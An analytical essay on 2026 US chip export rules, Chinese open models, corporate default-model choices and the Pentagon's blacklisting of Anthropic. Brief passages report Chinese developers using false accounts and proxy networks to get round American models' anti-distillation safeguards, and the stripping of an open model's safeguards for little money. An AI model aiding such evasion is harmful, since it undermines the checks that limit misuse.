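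In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to meet demand for its new model, Kimi K3, as Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. US limits on chips probably contributed to the shortage, though no American official decided which customers Moonshot should turn away.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, and the Commerce Department restated that requirement in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

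In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to require licenses for chip exports worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners could buy chips with few limits, China and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none, and most of the rest faced quotas. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the rule's new control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The control did not apply to open-weight models.

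Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime, the government loosened one control on China itself. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has allowed officials to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming refusal.

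### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips could still rent time on them over the internet from data centres in Malaysia or Japan, which had bought the chips legally. The rentals were lawful because Commerce Department opinions of 2009 and 2014 had treated cloud computing as outside export law, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

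A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of this route. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Separately, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau thinks buyers are unusually likely to pass them on.

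| Situation | Who needs a licence |
|---|---|
| A supplier ships chips to a Japanese data centre, knowing that it will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies | The supplier |
| A data centre that already has its chips starts providing that much to Chinese companies | The owner or operator |
| A data centre was already doing so before the rule | The data centre, within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) |
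| A supplier ships chips to a Malaysian company that has no Chinese customers | The supplier |
| A supplier ships chips to an American company's site in Malaysia that has no Chinese customers | Nobody, if the supplier reports the shipment |
| A data centre runs product recommendations for a Chinese online shop | Nobody |

The Chinese customer never applies. The duty falls on suppliers and data centres, which have to find out who ultimately owns each large customer.

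"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, gives about the same figure, 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s.

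This allowance is small for training, though it is enough for experiments and small models. An H100 manages about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision often used for training. A developer running 750 of these chips for 90 days at 40% of that rate would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At this pace, it would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the old diffusion rule began to control a model's weights.

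A developer probably couldn't train a large model by renting just under the limit from each of several data centres. Training one model across several sites requires networking them, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together sites networked to work as a unified whole. However, separate copies of a finished model can answer customers' questions from different sites without exchanging anything. The rule therefore restricts Chinese developers' ability to train models abroad much more than their ability to serve customers from there.

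The November rule also avoids the legal weakness of the June order against Anthropic, which treated the use of a model as an export. The rule instead controls the physical chip and what its owner does with it. Wiley thinks the rule narrows but does not overturn the Bureau's old position on cloud computing. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements, which will worry data centre operators that relied on the 2009 opinion.

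The procedure was good by the standards of the June order. The Bureau published a text with a numerical threshold, and companies can comment until 19 January 2027. But it asked for comments only after the rule took effect, and officials will judge each application case by case. The Treasury and the National Security Council, not the Bureau, wrote the rule, according to the Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such an arrangement before.

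One provision may affect competition among cloud companies more than it affects China. A Malaysian firm that wants advanced chips for Malaysian customers now has to wait for a licence, while an American rival's shipments there only have to be reported. Officials have some reason to trust companies under American law, but the exemption favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google in five large markets. Two of the three also develop frontier models.

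The rule formally abolishes the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, so the Commerce Department no longer lists any model's weights as a class of controlled technology. To keep a particular model from foreigners, officials can still send its developer another private letter.

### Longer waits for Kimi and GLM

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027. Cornelißen, citing The Information, notes that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3.

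The estimate assumes that Moonshot loses that access, which has not happened yet. Existing data centres have until February to get a licence, and some may succeed. Moonshot's people also have a reason to tell reporters that the rule hurts, if they hope Washington will soften it, and a reason to hide the extent of the harm from investors. The estimate is at least plausible. If training time rises in proportion as chips become scarcer, losing that access would roughly double the interval for a company with about half its computing power abroad.

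Z.AI has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One person told Reuters that American safeguards against copying had caused part of the delay and that the new chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November the company instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on a model a quarter of the size. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, the shortage has pushed Z.AI towards a method that needs fewer chips, which would make future chip limits less effective.

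Other customers get the computing power that Chinese companies give up. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have started looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. It also cites an index showing that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% from its level at the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Rental prices change for many reasons, but one would expect them to fall when a large group of buyers has to leave the market.

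Congress may soon restrict chip sales further. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The other two are the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. Together, the three bills cover chips and the machines that make them. By 8 December the House version of the defence bill contained all three, and Congress was on course to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

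The bills had been in preparation for months. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes their sudden progress to bipartisan anger at Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and to doubts about whether Nvidia's leaders had obeyed export law.

### Refusing Chinese customers and blocking distillation

American developers also voluntarily block Chinese companies from using their models. OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic went further and barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in a country Anthropic doesn't serve, wherever the company operates. For example, a London games studio majority-owned by a Chinese firm cannot buy access to Claude.

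Ownership is a crude test of danger, and the studio is probably harmless. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can oblige a parent company to hand over what its subsidiaries have. A developer can also check ownership in company records, but it can't check a customer's intentions that way. But the ban works best against honest customers. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used false accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where a request comes from, to collect answers from American models.

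The developers wanted the answers so they could train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. This saves computing power because the stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error that led to good answers. Distillation is therefore a partial substitute for chips, so a company that loses rented chips would normally distil more, and one that can no longer distil needs more chips.

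For this reason, the chip rule and the labs' defences, such as Anthropic's classifier against distillation, should do more together than either would alone. The delay to GLM-5.5 is the best available evidence that such defences work, though it comes from one unnamed person. The defences also make the service worse for ordinary customers, because they cause false alarms and hide some of how the model reached its answer.

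### Beijing's controls

China's rules for its AI developers mostly cover services offered within the country. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. This requirement does not cover foreigners' downloads of model weights. The State Council has encouraged such downloads by calling for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

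Chinese models may be becoming less open. The House committee's chairmen write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The first claim deserves some caution, because it is a second-hand report of something Beijing has only considered, and the chairmen want Americans to stop using these models.

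Such limits would affect only future models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that a company can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. A user who refuses the new terms keeps the old model but falls a little further behind each month. This puts much less pressure on users than Lutnick's action in June, when Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable in one evening.

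### Chinese models inside American companies

In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began investigating how American companies use Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results on 20 November. They chose three companies as examples.

| Company | Chinese model | Use |
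|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | 25 approved families of models | Various tasks, including one model embedded in a larger system |
| Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor | A base model from Moonshot | The foundation of its own flagship model, Composer 2 |

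Airbnb runs its versions of Chinese models on servers in the United States. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking in the parts of the committees' report it reviewed.

The chairmen compare the trend to small American telephone companies buying Huawei equipment because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen's own evidence suggests that Chinese models may be less expensive to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing the embedded model would take six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses.

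The comparison works better for the problem of finding the models. The public learned that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model only after an independent developer identified it. A company that buys Cursor for its programmers could have been using Moonshot's work without knowing, and so could that company's software customers. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help with this problem whatever one thinks of Chinese AI.

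The chairmen made twelve recommendations. The most restrictive would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Another would have the government support an American open-weight effort. The chairmen concede that no American developer currently offers an open model with the same mix of price and performance as the Chinese models. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, they say they examined whether US strategy keeps companies from having to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

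*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Silicon Valley had been arguing about a ban since Kimi K3 appeared in July. In August, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is Chinese state media and has an obvious interest, but the warning about costs is consistent with the chairmen's own findings on why companies chose these models.

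### How far behind, and how much cheaper

The best recent measure of the gap concerns cyberattacks. In September 2026 an American frontier developer, which the chairmen do not name, reported that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic announced in April. The public could therefore download a model with similar skill at building exploits about five months after that announcement.

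The chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas. Five months is close to six, and Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for some weeks before announcing it, so the true lag may have been six months. By September Anthropic had also moved on to Mythos 5.1. The change is that a model six months behind can now do more than it could before.

The date also shows how long a head start Project Glasswing's partners got. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. Z.AI's model came about three months later, so Anthropic was right that defenders had little time but somewhat overestimated how much. The House Homeland Security Committee says users can strip out the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

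If Chinese developers release models less often, the gap will grow between releases. Suppose a new open model arrives five months behind the frontier and the next one follows after T months. Just before the next release, the open model is 5 + T months behind, and over the whole cycle the average is

5 + T/2

For T = 6, the average lag is 8 months. For T = 12, it is 11 months, and a user at the end of the cycle is 17 months behind. These figures assume a single developer. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot release models at different times, and users can switch to whichever is newest, so the real gap would grow less.

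Price is harder to state in one figure, because the weights are usually free and the user pays for hardware. Eight B300s have enough memory for a model the size of GLM-5.4, and at the rental price above they cost 8 × $7.19 ≈ $57.50 an hour. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so $57.50 buys about 1.4 million. Renting the chips is cheaper if they produce more than that in an hour, or about 400 tokens per second. A server shared by many users can produce several times as much, but one that serves a small office and sits idle at night may well average less than 400.

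Airbnb has enough volume to save money by running Qwen on rented chips. Its two uses add up to about 330,000 tasks a day. If each took 500 output tokens, a made-up but reasonable figure, Anthropic would charge about $6,600 a day for Fable's output alone, while eight rented chips cost about $1,400. The real saving would be smaller because Airbnb would also need spare chips for busy hours and engineers to maintain them. Qwen's price advantage is probably narrower over cheaper American models, which a sensible company would choose over Fable for summarising support calls. Part of Qwen's appeal is also that Airbnb can retrain it on its own data.

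Low prices might not last if they depend on subsidy. The chairmen write that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with the help of state funds. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that China is using state money to kill competition. Raising prices once rivals have gone, the usual worry about selling below cost, is difficult with a model customers already have. The seller can charge only for the next one, and customers will pay for it only if it is much better than their current model.

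### Do open models limit gatekeepers' power?

A developer that restricts its best model gains market power only if the people it excludes have nothing nearly as good. Open models limit this gain. Besanson's tier gap, τ, compares a withheld model with the best one on general sale. The comparison should also include free models that anyone can run, and a strong one shrinks the gap even if the developer keeps its own model restricted. By September, Z.AI's model had reduced the gap for Mythos Preview on building exploits to nearly zero.

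Open models also limit what a gatekeeper can charge the customers it accepts. Let v_F be the value of a job done with the frontier model, v_O its value done with the open one, c the cost of running the open one, and s the cost to the customer of switching. The most the gatekeeper can charge before the customer leaves is

p = c + (v_F − v_O) + s

Suppose a job is worth $10 with the frontier model and $9 with the open one, running the open one costs $1, and switching is free. The gatekeeper can then charge up to $2. Switching costs raise that limit for a company that already uses the frontier model and lower it for one that uses the open model. DoorDash, for example, would want a discount to make six months of rebuilding worthwhile.

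Anthropic's price per token for its Mythos models fell by more than two thirds between April and November, which fits this account, but competition from OpenAI or cheaper computing could explain the fall equally well. The House investigation is better evidence because it found large companies that considered American models but chose free ones, partly to save money.

It also shows that sales statistics overstate concentration. Airbnb and DoorDash paid Chinese developers nothing, so their use of these models does not appear in figures on API purchases, such as those Besanson reports for the spring. In those figures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together contributed 2,049 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. If companies did a fifth of all their AI work on models they ran themselves, which the figures omit, each of the three shares would shrink by a fifth and their contribution would fall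 to 2,049 × 0.8² ≈ 1,311. Nobody knows the true fraction, which is one of the chairmen's complaints.

The American side can weaken this check on gatekeepers, however, because Chinese developers have relied on rented American chips and on answers from American models, and both are now harder to get. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) notes that delays give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep professional customers. A policy aimed at the Chinese military therefore also reduces the competition that three American companies face at home. Officials may think the policy is still worth it, but they should count the reduced competition as a drawback.

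### Do gates push users towards models nobody controls?

The three companies in the House report chose Chinese models because they were cheap, good and easy to adapt. None of the companies lacked access to American models in general, so the opposite complaint, that restrictions drive people to models no developer can monitor or withdraw, is mostly wrong in their case. The committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April, the same month Anthropic first restricted Mythos Preview, so the restrictions of 2026 cannot have caused the use that prompted the letters.

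The complaint is more plausible for people whom access restrictions actually exclude, such as Chinese-owned firms abroad, small security companies that fail Anthropic's checks and foreign customers who remember June. No one has published figures on what these groups do next. Hosting services have the data for a useful comparison of open model use inside and outside the United States before, during and after the eighteen days without Fable. The effect may well be small, because Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout.

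Attackers matter most for safety. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports that the House chairmen cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. The developer of a closed model might have noticed the pattern and closed the account. But even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone, the attacker would have had good reason to avoid it if it was fully monitored. Monitoring drives criminals away from closed models more than restricting access does, and few people would give it up for that reason.

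Open models can still be partly monitored and recalled. Airbnb can watch what its own assistant does, and American courts can order the company to stop running it. But no single developer can see misuse across thousands of users, or repair or withdraw the model for all of them. Testers, however, don't need anyone's permission to examine an open model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, assessed Z.AI's model and called it the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyber work, while Britain's AI Security Institute could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The House chairmen warn that these open models may behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations would miss, and a tester who finds a fault in a downloaded model can only tell people about it.

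Both claims assume that users can easily replace a restricted model with an open one. If they can, the company restricting access gains little market power, and the restriction protects the public for only a short time. Otherwise, the restriction does more for both public safety and the company's profits. Someone who argues that open models make Anthropic's restrictions harmless to competition should therefore expect those restrictions to do little for security after the first few months.

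### A wider gap, or a federal bar

If the gap grows, it will matter most for difficult work. In the example above, if the open model fell so far behind that the job was worth only $6 with it, the gatekeeper could charge up to $5. For summarising a support call, the older model is already good enough, so v_F − v_O stays near zero however much frontier models improve. A wider gap would give American developers more power over drug companies, chip designers and security firms, but would change little for Airbnb.

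The same gap would give defenders a longer head start. If attackers had to wait a year for a comparable open model, partners would have twelve months to fix the flaws Mythos found, compared with about five in 2026. But defenders without access would also have to wait a year for a free substitute. Stronger chip controls would therefore make it more important for Anthropic and OpenAI to give small and foreign defenders access.

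A bar on Chinese models in federal contract work would not require Airbnb or DoorDash to change anything unless they took on such work. A software company that sells to both the government and private customers probably would have to change, and it might remove the Chinese model from all its products because keeping two versions is expensive. Without a competitive American open model, much of that business would go to closed American ones. The bar would then strengthen the gatekeepers even though their models were no better.

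The security case for the ban is reasonable. A model with a hidden fault could do real damage inside a defence contractor or a power grid, and the committees found procurement records showing that the Chinese military sought some of the same model families. But a ban affects only buyers who obey it, and they are the easiest to monitor. It would not stop the kind of attacker who breached the Korean banks. It also fits awkwardly with the White House framework, because the government would be forbidding its contractors to use a kind of model that the framework exempts from review before release.

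The order of the chairmen's recommendations therefore matters. If the government first helps to produce an American open model that matches Qwen or Kimi on price, contractors will have an alternative when the bar takes effect, and open models will remain a check on closed developers. If the bar comes first, contractors will sign contracts with closed developers and rebuild their software around those developers' models. A good open model released two years later will then have to save contractors enough money to cover the cost of undoing that work.

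## Default models and approved-vendor lists

Office workers rarely choose which AI model they use. Their employer signs a contract with a supplier and blocks most alternatives, and the software comes with a default model. A better or cheaper model can be on general sale for months before workers can try it. Some buyers are large enough to restrict other organizations' choices too. In March 2026, the US Department of Defense barred its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

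### How a company narrows its own choice

Suppose an insurance broker with 400 office staff wants an AI assistant. Its security team has to find out where each supplier stores data, how long it keeps the data, who can read it and which other firms handle it. This might take three people weeks, so the broker reviews only two suppliers, probably starting with the company that already runs its email. Its lawyers prefer a single contract because they have only one set of terms to track and the discount is larger for 400 users than for 200. Once the contract starts, the IT department approves that assistant and blocks other chatbots on the office network, since an employee could paste a customer's medical history into one of them. The assistant comes with a default model, and staff who are busy processing claims don't change it.

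Each of these decisions is sensible, but together they mean that about five people chose a model for 400 people before the next generation of models existed.

The best evidence on how much defaults matter comes from web search. In his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, the US judge Amit Mehta found that Bing handled about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, but only a tiny share of all searches. Part of that difference may arise because people who keep using Edge like Microsoft's products. But Google also paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, largely to be the default in Apple's browser, and it is unlikely to have paid that much if people readily changed the setting.

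Suppose that eight months later the broker sees a rival assistant it likes better. These are invented but plausible costs of moving:

| Cost of moving | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New security and legal review | | $40,000 |
| Re-testing 80 automated tasks | 80 × 3 days × $600 | $144,000 |
| Retraining staff | 400 people × 2 hours × $60 | $48,000 |
| **Total** | | **$232,000** |

At $30 per person a month, the broker pays its current supplier $144,000 a year. Switching to a rival that charged 20% less would save $28,800 a year, so the broker would need eight years to recover the cost of switching. If the rival were free, recovering that cost would still take nineteen months.

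Better quality is a stronger reason to switch. If the rival's model saved each employee ten minutes a week for 48 weeks a year, the broker would gain $192,000 a year and recover its costs in about fifteen months. By then its current supplier would probably have caught up, since leads at the frontier have tended to last months, so the broker is right to stay.

Re-testing is the largest item because instructions tuned to one model often work differently with another, and somebody has to check the results. A company can reduce this work by keeping a set of its own tasks with known correct answers. Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, reported in June 2026 that it had gone further and retrained an open Chinese model on examples labelled by its own experts. The retrained model scored 84.7% on six document-analysis tasks, while the frontier models scored below 80%, and it cost about one-fourteenth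 as much to run. Six tasks at one firm don't prove much about other companies. But Bridgewater could also use the labelled examples to test any supplier's next model in an afternoon, which the insurance broker can't do.

### The defaults at Microsoft, Apple and Salesforce

Microsoft added Claude to parts of its workplace assistant, Copilot, in September 2025, but said OpenAI's models would continue to power the product. Employees could switch to Claude for some tasks, such as research and building agents, but only if their company's administrator had allowed it.

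Apple gives its users less choice. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would build on Google's Gemini. Apple uses those models for features such as its assistant, Siri, so many iPhone owners may never learn that Google is involved. The companies did not announce any way for users to choose a different model for Siri. Users can install another company's chatbot as a separate app, which works well for tasks such as writing a letter but is a poor substitute for Siri when controlling the phone.

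Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, reportedly made Claude the default model in late August 2026. According to Tunguz, a venture investor, the change covers Agentforce, its product for building AI agents, and the workplace chat service Slack. He calls this take-it-or-leave-it and thinks buyers will have to negotiate for the right to change the model. His account deserves some caution, because the same post wrongly says the June shutdown of Fable affected only users outside the United States. He also uses "default" and "hardcoded" interchangeably, although an administrator can change a default in the settings, while avoiding a hardcoded model requires changing products.

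These deals tie customers more closely to Microsoft, Apple or Salesforce than to the company whose model they use. If Salesforce wants to replace Claude, its engineers can test a replacement once and move every customer together, which is far cheaper than thousands of brokers each spending $232,000. A developer that wins a default gains a very large number of users in one deal and can lose them the same way. That probably increases competition between the largest developers. Small developers benefit much less because they can't promise Apple enough computing power for every iPhone.

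### Windsurf and suppliers that compete with their customers

A firm that builds its product on another company's model also risks the supplier entering its market. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models, on which the start-up's coding assistant relied heavily. OpenAI was then in talks to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic was promoting its own coding product, Claude Code, to the same programmers. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had wanted to pay for all the capacity it used.

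Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for long-term customers. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic wanted to weaken a competitor of Claude Code.

Later events favour Kaplan's explanation. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, Cognition, another start-up, bought what remained of Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access. Windsurf still competed with Claude Code, so competition alone cannot have been the reason for the cut-off. But OpenAI did not own Windsurf in June, and Windsurf's users suffered because of a deal that never closed.

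Anthropic had power over Windsurf whatever its motive. A developer that sells a model can see which kinds of application are growing from how much its customers buy, without reading anyone's confidential data. It can then build a rival application, and it controls whether its customers' applications keep working. Besanson's worry about sellers that make their own applications fits Windsurf better than the Mythos restrictions, because Anthropic gave no safety reason for cutting Windsurf off.

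A similar dispute in November 2026 did less damage. Tunguz reports that OpenAI cut off the coding tool Cursor on 12 November, after Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor, and cited earlier breaches of contract by Musk's companies. OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic increased Cursor's allocation of Claude the same day. If these figures are right, Cursor hardly needed OpenAI. Losing Claude hurt Windsurf much more because its users particularly wanted that model. Anthropic increased Cursor's allocation even though it sells a competing product, which suggests that a supplier will often keep serving a rival if the rival pays well and somebody else would take the business.

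### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government argued in court in May 2026 that the military could not rely on Anthropic because the company might "pull the plug" over its ideological views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

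In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Meanwhile, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

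On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic called these threats contradictory, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that its product was essential. A buyer can badly need something from a supplier it doesn't trust, so the threats aren't quite contradictory. But if the department really feared sabotage by Anthropic, it would be unwise to force the company to keep supplying it.

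Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, so the case went to two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Supply-chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
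| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Left it in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

The designation under the 2018 law was therefore still in force in November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split between the judges also makes a rehearing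 more likely.

### What the designation means for contractors

Hegseth's announcement went much further than the law allowed. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, explained that Section 3252 lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems, but doesn't let him order every defence contractor to stop dealing with that supplier. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) told the company's customers that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

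The rule was still broad within defence work. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the ban into all current and future contracts with the defence industry. In April, after the courts' conflicting early rulings, MeriTalk reported that contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere.

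That distinction is hard to follow in practice. An engineering firm that earned 30% of its revenue from the Pentagon, for example, could give its staff two assistants and track which documents they used Claude for, or it could take Claude off the approved list. The second option is cheaper and safer for the manager who has to sign the compliance form. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

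Judge Lin's order records some early effects of the designation. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on work that Claude had already helped to produce.

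Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. It had an obvious reason to give a high figure in a lawsuit, but the government submitted no evidence against the estimate. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that no agency had yet terminated a federal contract. Judge Lin thought these facts showed only that her injunction had worked.

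### Why the two courts disagreed

The government's written case for the Section 3252 designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence in California contradicted this. Once Anthropic hands over a finished model, it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or turn it off. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged version in future.

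Anthropic could cut Windsurf off within days because Anthropic ran the model on computing capacity it controlled. By contrast, it could refuse to sell the Pentagon its next model but could not remove the one already on military systems, so officials who wanted protection against a sudden cut-off largely had it.

Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Agencies were reportedly starting to use Mythos while the government defended the designation in court.

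The appeals court in Washington treated the same dispute as a contract disagreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Katsas noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had several times stopped it from doing tasks government users wanted. He also thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more AI regulation.

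Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, while the 2018 law covers "any person". The majority held that the 2018 law let the department judge Anthropic by what it does, without having to show a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had aimed the law at people who secretly subvert a product, and that the majority had extended it to a supplier that openly enforces its contract.

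Henderson's reading seems better. The law lists sabotage and "maliciously" adding unwanted functions just before the more general word "manipulate", and a restriction printed in a contract is nearly the opposite of sabotage. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for any technology company with restrictive licence terms. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but its concern follows fairly directly from the majority's reasoning.

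The Pentagon's worry is still reasonable. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. Few people would want a general to do that during an attack. The usual solution is to buy from another vendor, which both Anthropic and Judge Lin accepted the Pentagon could do. It could also fairly require that a contractor's weapons software contain no model with such limits. It is much harder to see what the military gains by stopping the same contractor from using Claude to edit a progress report.

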